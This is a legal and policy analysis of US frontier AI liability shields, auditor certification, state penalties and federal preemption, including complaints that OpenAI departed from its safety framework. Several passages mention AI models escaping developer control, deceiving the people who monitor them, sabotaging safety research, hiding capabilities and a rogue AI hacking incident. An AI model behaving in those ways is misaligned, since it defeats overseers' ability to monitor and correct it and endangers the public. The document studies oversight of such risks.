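### SB 813 in 2025

McNerney's bill originally included an affirmative defence. Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Applicants for designation had to submit a plan for auditing developers and addressing specific dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape their developers' control. The plan also had to specify how long a certificate would last and how large an update would require a new one.

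The Attorney General would have judged the applicant's staff, methods and independence from the AI industry, but could not have changed the plan. Each designation would have lasted three years, but the Attorney General could have revoked it early on several grounds, including obsolete methods or significant harm caused by a model that the organisation had certified.

In return, a defendant facing a claim for personal injury or property damage would have had a complete defence if the model had a valid certificate at the time of the injury. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The defence was not limited to developers, so the overdosed patient might also have lost her case against the doctor.

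Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity." In their example, a company buys certified AI for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not hold either the company or the developer liable, because neither intended the death.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, and several advocacy groups opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress also opposed it, even though their members include companies that might have used the defence. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care" and thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers. TechNet preferred to build on established standards bodies such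 as the International Organization for Standardization. The industry groups' opposition is a reason to doubt that companies will accept verification whenever a state offers a liability shield in return, since they may want to know the standard first.

McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, and to limit the presumption to developers. The patient could have overcome it by "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". She would probably have needed only to produce such evidence, not to outweigh the certificate. The presumption would also have given the developer little protection against a product liability claim that doesn't depend on carelessness, which the original defence would have defeated. The presumption might have mattered most if the patient had relied on a presumption of her own, for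 example because the developer had broken a safety statute.

The committee approved the amended bill by 10 votes to 0. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned of potentially significant costs to the Department of Justice, and the Appropriations Committee held the bill on 23 May, according to BillTrack50. In January 2026, the Appropriations Committee approved a new version, under which a state commission would designate verifiers, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

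### The laws Newsom signed in September 2026

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, has no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption, and it creates no commission. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to work out, by 1 January 2028, how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, but it does not require developers to hire them.

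One sentence deals with lawsuits over harm from an AI system. It makes the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The only protection left is therefore evidence of care, the weakest of the four.

Even that may give developers little they did not already have. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that a company could already argue in court that following good industry standards fulfilled its duty of care. The new sentence mainly makes it harder to dispute whether an audit is relevant. It doesn't specify which side the audit should help, so if an auditor had warned the developer that it tested minor updates poorly, the overdosed patient could use the audit against the developer.

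It is also unclear what will count as a standard under the law. The agency must identify existing standards when it writes its criteria for auditors, but nothing clearly requires it to decide how safe a model should be. Until it identifies some standards, the sentence about lawsuits cannot apply.

Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment organisation, had supported the two as companion bills. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct "covered" AI audits, which SB 813 defines as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove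 an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The digest mentions no protection from lawsuits for companies that hire a registered auditor.

### Illinois's SB 3444

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have given developers much stronger protection from liability, with much weaker conditions. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human.

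To qualify for immunity under the bill, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release and publish a transparency report. The developer wrote the protocol itself and did not need an outside audit. The bill only required the developer to follow the protocol until release, so it could have kept its immunity even if it later failed to monitor the model as promised.

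A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. Federal testing came closest to outside verification, but the models did not have to pass the tests. The bill also accepted compliance with a similar law in another state, so a developer already obeying California's SB 53 could probably have gained immunity in Illinois without taking any new precautions.

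The size threshold produced a perverse result. A careless developer could have been immune if its model had killed 100 people, but the victims' families could have sued if it had killed 99 and injured nobody else. The overdosed patient could also have sued, because a single injury fell far below the threshold.

Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that intent or recklessness was an unusual standard for companies that carry out highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI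 case. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in exchange for very little.

OpenAI changed its position in May. In written testimony, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (Transformer, reproduced in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it helped to harmonise state and national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on that provision for an endorsement.

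That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, because almost all of the bill's provisions for developers were conditions for receiving the liability shield. A developer that published nothing would have gone without the shield but broken no rule. Removing the shield would therefore have left very little of the bill to support.

By then both companies had endorsed SB 315, the bill that became Illinois's safety law. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May without voting on it, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

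### The federal RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower immunity in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect an AI developer from liability when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer would first have to publish a model card, which describes the model and its limitations, and a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. It would also have to keep both documents available.

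The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) denies that this is blanket immunity. Lummis argues that professionals remain responsible for checking an AI system's output and for their own advice, and that the published documents would help them choose their tools. This makes sense if the professional is better placed than the developer to catch an error. For example, a doctor who prescribes blood thinners every week might well notice a dose more than twice the normal size.

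The bill works less well for errors that a careful professional would miss. The patient would have no negligence claim against the doctor, because the doctor was not careless, and the developer would be immune. According to Particle News' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*, a developer would keep its immunity only if it updated its documents within 30 days of discovering a significant failure, and would have none for recklessness or fraud. If the engineers found the fault on 1 March and the developer had published nothing about it by 15 April, when the patient received the overdose, the developer would lose its immunity and she might be able to sue it.

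The bill had not left the Senate Commerce Committee by June 2026, as PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* shows.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

The most common objection to certification is that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards, causing "a race to the bottom". Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, told the committee that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them. The bill's 2025 text would also have had certifiers audit their own independence.

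Supporters could reply that a lax certifier risked losing its designation if a model it had approved caused significant harm. That risk would have given certifiers a reason to be strict, but they would have lost their designation only after an accident, and the committee's staff doubted that the Attorney General could monitor them continuously. McNerney agreed to add rules on conflicts of interest, including disclosure of donors and income from certification.

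The signed version of SB 813 lets auditors accept payment at reasonable market rates from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. As in Illinois, a developer could still replace a strict auditor the next year.

AB 1405 has further rules on auditor independence, although legislators relaxed one of them. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final digest, an auditor must not have any relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, and must not seek or accept a job there during the audit. Auditors could apparently apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

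Verifiers' competence is a separate problem. BSA, a software industry trade group, complained in August 2026 that SB 813 set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. The law leaves the agency to develop those qualifications.

A biased audit does more harm when certification gives the developer stronger protection from liability. If certification is a complete defence, it ends the plaintiff's case no matter who paid for the audit. If it is only evidence, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask the auditor in front of the jury how much the developer paid for the audit and how many others it has commissioned.

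### Certificates that go out of date

A certificate describes a model as it was when examined, but developers keep updating their models and users keep finding new uses for them. The committee's staff argued that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. Companies using the model might even avoid looking, because they would lose their protection only for intentional misconduct, and intent is harder to prove against a company that didn't know about a danger.

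Three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, gave the extreme example of an armed AI drone accidentally shooting down a passenger aircraft. They argued that under the original bill, the developer would keep its defence even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate and the Attorney General was acting against the certifier.

McNerney answered that independent experts could adapt their standards more quickly than the state. That is plausible, and the certifiers' plans had to explain when an update would require a new certificate. But faster standards don't help the overdosed patient, who was injured by an update too small to require a new certificate. The developer knew about the fault in March and did nothing, yet its January certificate would have protected it from liability in April.

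Legislators could reduce this problem by making protection depend on what the developer does after certification. For instance, a developer could lose protection if it fails to promptly report and fix a newly discovered fault. The 30-day rule attributed to the RISE Act works in roughly this way, though it only requires the developer to disclose the fault. This kind of condition would bring back some of the uncertainty that a liability shield is meant to remove, because a court would have to decide when the developer learned of the fault and whether it responded quickly enough.

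### Victims without compensation

Even when it works as intended, a liability shield leaves some injured people without compensation. The Consumer Attorneys of California objected that "an unjustified affirmative defense" would take away the rights of people harmed under inadequate standards. The defence would also have protected developers whose certifiers had made a mistake. The committee's staff noted that a certifier's only penalty would have been losing its designation, which would not have compensated the people harmed.

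The best reply is that many of these victims would recover little anyway, because negligence is hard to prove. A patient might reasonably prefer a lower chance of injury to a lawsuit she would probably lose. But this assumes that certification prevents accidents, which nobody has yet tested for frontier models. It is also a poor reason to deny compensation to a patient who has the emails and could win.

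A state could require certified developers to carry insurance that pays victims regardless of fault, or to contribute to a compensation fund. Developers' costs would be more predictable, and victims would not need to prove carelessness. SB 3444 contained neither requirement, and the committee's analysis of SB 813 does not mention them.

Weakening the liability shield protects victims but gives developers less reason to seek an audit. Under the signed version of SB 813, a developer that hires an independent verifier pays for the audit and gets more evidence for a future trial, but that evidence, like the developer's own safety tests, may help the plaintiff. A developer with doubts about its safety practices might reasonably decide not to hire a verifier.

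## The case against state penalties and for federal rules

Some opponents of state penalties think AI developers should face few safety penalties from any government. Others accept penalties but want Congress to set them, because a frontier model reaches users in every state at once. Politicians and companies often make both arguments together, but the two lead to different laws. If Congress cancelled the state laws and put nothing in their place, only the first group would be satisfied.

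The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Few penalties of any kind

President Donald Trump argued in September 2026 that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies and that restrictions could benefit China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Breaking into a computer network is already a crime, and people can sue over fraud and injuries caused by carelessness. If those laws are adequate, a special penalty for AI developers would mostly add paperwork.

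The argument about China has some merit. The three state laws also cover Chinese developers whose models are available in those states, but an attorney general would struggle to collect from a Chinese company that publishes its weights online and has no American assets. In practice, the penalties fall on American companies. But they are small: a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and is unlikely to determine which country leads in AI.

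The claim that existing authority suffices is weaker when applied to disclosure. Criminal law can punish a break-in, but it doesn't generally require a developer to tell the state that a model has been deceiving the people who monitor it.

The administration also worries about small companies. In a case against Colorado's AI discrimination law, the Justice Department argued that the law's requirements would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups" (quoted in Prentzel, 2026, *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*). That objection doesn't apply to the million-dollar penalties in the frontier laws, because only large developers can owe them.

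Industry's best-known estimate of the cost of state AI laws comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade association CCIA. In November 2025, he estimated that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which Wagener counted 131 enacted in 2025. The frontier laws regulate a handful of companies, so the estimate doesn't measure how much investment, if any, their penalty clauses discourage.

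### One national rulebook

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards instead of a patchwork of 50 state laws, according to Insurance Journal. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, made the case for them on 1 December 2026 at a Washington debate on federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim is a harmonised national approach.

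As an example of conflicting duties, Schruers cited some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also warned that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

The three frontier laws do not conflict in this way. A developer can generally satisfy all three by following the strictest one on each point. In a July 2026 client alert on the Illinois act, the law firm Crowell & Moring advised developers that the core duties are similar enough for a single compliance programme. When OpenAI endorsed the Illinois act, it acknowledged that the three states "are beginning to create a de facto national framework".

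A better argument for federal rules is that even identical state laws can produce repeated penalties for the same violation. One late report can already lead to three penalties. If all 50 states copied New York's clause, that report could cost up to $50 million as a first violation and $150 million as a subsequent one. Each state's courts would also decide what "severity" and "violation" mean in their own statute, and no national court could settle those meanings for every state.

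The state laws may also diverge. If California adopts the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's panel recommended, developers everywhere will have to meet it, although only Californians elected the legislators who chose it. It is reasonable to object to this when the dangers cross state lines. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, said at the same debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks of this kind, while states handle matters such as fraud and children's safety.

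The federal government also has expertise that states lack. Suppose a state attorney general wants to prove that a developer lied about its model's ability to help build a nuclear weapon. The relevant facts may be classified, and the people who understand them work for the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories. But many cases under the current clauses would need much less expertise. For example, proving that a company filed a report late mainly requires evidence of when it discovered the incident and when it filed the report.

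### The attorneys general's reply

On 23 September 2026, a coalition of 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, wrote to the leaders of Congress. They cited the Hugging Face attack and asked for immediate federal regulation. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), they wanted any federal scheme to include:

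- expert federal oversight of safety testing and standards;
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings;
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who are free from pressure to maximise profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- a ban on preempting state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

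The coalition described itself as bipartisan, but *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) identifies only one Republican signatory, Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond. Republican interest in state enforcement is wider than that suggests. In an August letter, 15 Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird and including Drummond, had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests.

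The coalition argued that AI companies' incentives make them unlikely to act with "sufficient speed or effectiveness", which supports regulation but doesn't show that states should enforce it. A better reason for state enforcement is that if only a federal agency can sue, an administration that dislikes the law can stop enforcing it. State attorneys general could still sue, and some of them will usually belong to the other party.

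Congress could keep state enforcement as a backup without having 50 sets of rules. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, state attorneys general can sue companies that break a federal standard. A similar AI law would give developers one set of duties, although Congress would still have to decide whether several states could collect for the same violation.

At least one member of the coalition has been open to this arrangement. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* that preemption would be appropriate if federal rules were "robust and protective" and states could enforce them. The September letter, which Colorado also signed, rejected preemption without that qualification.

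### Removing state penalties by statute

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject. For example, Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* recounts that Congress barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would have barred states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably have suspended all three penalty clauses.

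A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would "weaponize" it in court against other state measures (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia, who signed their letter, objected at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Nearly all the violations that carry state penalties fall under those subjects. The word "new" could spare laws already in force, but a developer could argue that any state duty beyond the federal ones is new. The bill would preserve generally applicable law, so the family of someone killed in an AI-assisted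 attack could still sue for negligence.

Trahan has since proposed a version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A floor could be hard to apply. If Congress set a five-day reporting deadline and a maximum penalty of $10 million, New York's 72-hour deadline would be more protective than the federal law, but its $1 million maximum for a first violation would not. Unless Congress explained how to compare the two laws, a court might have to decide whether to keep all, part or none of the state clause.

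Congress is unlikely to remove the state penalties soon. Pending bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. But Trump can veto a stronger federal law, and Democrats would need substantial Republican support to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override him.

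### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to try to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the order's target as an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order directs the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy.

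An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, as the law firm Manatt explains in *The Coming AI Preemption War*. The Justice Department's task force has to persuade a judge that the state law is invalid. Its grounds include existing federal regulations and the constitutional limits on state control of interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

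The order also makes a state with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of its grant under BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband internet. The withheld part is for purposes other than building networks. If a state gave up this money rather than repeal its AI law, developers would still owe any penalties under that law. The condition is also open to challenge. The Supreme Court ruled in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that Congress can attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the purpose of the spending, but Congress did not make these grants depend on a state's AI laws.

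The administration's main court case so far concerns Colorado's AI discrimination law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined about two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination to promote diversity. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The equal protection argument would be little use against the frontier laws, which don't regulate discrimination.

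Federal agencies have moved more slowly. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC has that authority, it would have trouble finding that a state rule against false statements about catastrophic risk conflicts with federal law, which also forbids companies to deceive consumers.

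The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that 24 attorneys general cited the Tenth Amendment in comments to the commission. The amendment reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. That argument would be weak against a statute, because Congress can regulate companies that do business across state lines. It is stronger against an agency acting without a statute, and Crowell & Moring considers it unclear whether an FCC standard could preempt state laws unless Congress clearly delegated that power.

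The administration has had more success with political pressure, at least in a Republican state. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on frontier AI. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. New York's governor, by contrast, signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

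### The interstate commerce objection

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause.

xAI made two arguments under it against Colorado, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It argued that the state was controlling conduct elsewhere, because the law applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident. It also argued that the law failed a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a burden on interstate commerce must not be clearly excessive compared with the local benefits.

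Neither argument looks strong against the frontier laws. The penalty clauses treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although nearly all the pork came from other states. The justices refused to strike down a law merely because it had large practical effects elsewhere.

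The balancing test also favours the states. Large developers already write safety frameworks, and publishing documents and filing reports costs little compared with their revenue. A judge would compare that cost with the benefit of early warning about an attack that could kill a state's residents. New York's registration rule is somewhat more open to challenge because it bars an unregistered company from operating a frontier model in the state, but filing a form and paying a fee is a modest burden.

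A challenge to a state penalty would be strongest if the conduct occurred entirely outside the state. Suppose a Texas company has an unreleased model that deceives its engineers in Texas, and New York seeks a penalty because the company did not report the incident to the state. The company could argue that New York was regulating conduct that occurred only in Texas. *Ross* left open some challenges to laws that directly regulate out-of-state dealings with no connection to the state. New York could answer that the company sells other models to New Yorkers and that the unreleased model could attack computers anywhere.

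### The compelled speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. According to Manatt, the task force has considered using it against California's SB 53. This objection is more serious than the interstate commerce objection because the penalties mostly enforce duties to publish or report something.

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can compel a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the reports would force companies to take positions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice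 v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material.

The penalty for false statements is the easiest to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. It could become harder to defend if an attorney general used it against an executive's essay on whether AI might destroy humanity, because such an essay is political debate as well as corporate communication. The good-faith exception would help the executive. The incident reporting penalty also looks secure, since a report describes an event and goes to a government agency, like an employer's report of a workplace death.

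The framework requirement is the most vulnerable. A developer that believes catastrophic risks are exaggerated must still explain publicly how it assesses them, and it could argue that the state is forcing it to join a debate on the state's terms. California could answer that the developer is describing its own safety practices, which is closer to a drug company explaining how it tests its drugs than to a company stating an opinion about hate speech.

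SB 53's weak standards help California defend the law against a compelled-speech challenge, because a developer can write that it thinks a particular risk is negligible and takes no special precautions. A law that required stronger statements about the danger would be easier to attack. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the penalty for not following one would probably become useless too, because companies could stop writing frameworks.

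### What federal law would penalise

Federal penalties could be much larger than the states'. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A company that deployed such a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. After 30 days it would owe at least $30 million, thirty times California's maximum for one violation. A developer that complied would not owe the penalty merely because its test results were alarming.

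Trahan has not released the full text of her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, so its penalties cannot yet be compared with those in state laws. Lau and colleagues report that it would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Other federal bills deal with damages instead of penalties. The AI LEAD Act would create a product liability claim, and the RISE Act would shield some developers from lawsuits.

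The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and has no penalties. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the government cannot enforce those promises. If a large frontier developer that signed the accord dropped its auditor but kept telling the public that the auditor was checking its controls on catastrophic risk, California could seek a penalty for a false statement under SB 53. Federal preemption could remove SB 53 and other state laws.

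## Whether a violation can be proved before a catastrophe

The state can prove some violations of a frontier AI law with little more than the developer's website. If a large developer releases a frontier model without a transparency report, the Attorney General can show when the model came out and that the report is missing, without needing a victim or an expert on catastrophic risk. Proof is harder when the violation happened inside the company, and harder still when it depends on how dangerous a model was.

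Supporters of disclosure duties expect the state to catch broken promises early. When Anthropic argued against SB 1047 in 2024, it doubted that officials could judge a company's precautions before anything went wrong. In 2026, a watchdog's complaints about OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack publicly tested both views under California's SB 53.

### Obstacles in the wording of SB 53

SB 53 only requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each required topic (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). The Attorney General therefore has to find a promise in the framework before showing that the developer broke it.

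Suppose one developer writes that it tests every model for hacking skills before release and publishes the score. If a score is missing, that is a violation. Another developer writes that it runs such tests "where appropriate". If it skips one, it can say the test was not appropriate for that model, and the state would have to show that no reasonable reading of the sentence allowed the developer to skip it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that officials can monitor and enforce, but how well that works depends on how specific the commitments are.

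The 30-day window for publishing amendments can also leave the state unsure which version of a promise applied.

Other cases depend on the words "material" and "foreseeable" in the definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk. The state's expert puts the chance that the model will help someone kill more than 50 people at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the company's expert puts it at 1 in a million. The Attorney General has to prove only that the risk was probably large enough to count as material and that the company could have foreseen it, even if the attack itself was unlikely. But SB 53 gives no figure for "material". The state's best evidence might be an internal test result that contradicts the company's announcement.

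These words matter much less if a developer skips a test it promised to run, because that is a violation whether or not the test would have revealed a material risk.

In cases about false statements, the state also has to deal with SB 53's good-faith exception, and the law does not specify which side has to prove good faith.

Most of the evidence is inside the company. A developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators can request it. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. An outside watchdog can compare a company's framework with its published safety reports, but can't check whether its engineers followed it.

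A company can invite outside investigators and still limit what they learn. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes the terms on which the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. These limits matter legally because California's reporting deadline starts when an incident is discovered. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

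### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as an AI watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by departing from its own safety policies.

In February 2026 The Midas Project complained that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), models at that level had to have safeguards to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do.

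OpenAI replied that it needed them only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate" that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it released with the model.

The ambiguity could make a simple case difficult. Under the Midas Project's reading, the state would only have to show that the model had reached the high-risk level and that the safeguards were missing. Under OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model could work alone for long periods, which would require experts and access to the model.

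A judge would have to choose between the readings, and the usual rules of interpretation conflict. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, which would help the state, but they often read a penalty provision in the defendant's favour. A framework resembles both, since the company writes it and the state enforces it with a penalty. OpenAI's clarification deserves some suspicion, because a company that explains an old promise on the day it releases a model may be reinterpreting the promise to suit the release.

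### The complaint about missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a new document that describes risk tiers from one to three. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of at least three further violations. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of their system cards, the safety reports published with the models, mentioned a tier. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that companies could choose their own rules but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

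OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the May document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations.

That defence is weak insofar as it suggests the new document isn't binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, and names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the entity responsible for compliance. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, whatever its reasons for writing it. The Attorney General would also have to prove that each model exceeded the computing threshold, which would require OpenAI's records unless the company conceded the point.

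OpenAI also could not easily claim that it had already dropped the tiers. If it had changed the framework before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, it would have had to publish the change by the end of August. That defence might have been available for Astra, which came out less than two weeks before the complaint.

Identifying the promise that OpenAI broke would be harder. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to give each new model a tier in four categories of risk, but OpenAI says only that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but never expressly promises to publish a tier. Its wording also differs between the categories.

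| Risk category | Tiers in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three, which OpenAI uses as "measurable thresholds" for decisions |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Three, defined mainly by biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None set out; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |
| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls "exploratory" except for risks from AI that improves itself |

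OpenAI's promise is firmest on cyberattacks, where the missing tier mattered least. The company had publicly rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini describes that level as covering models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks on their own. This is close to the top tier of the newer framework.

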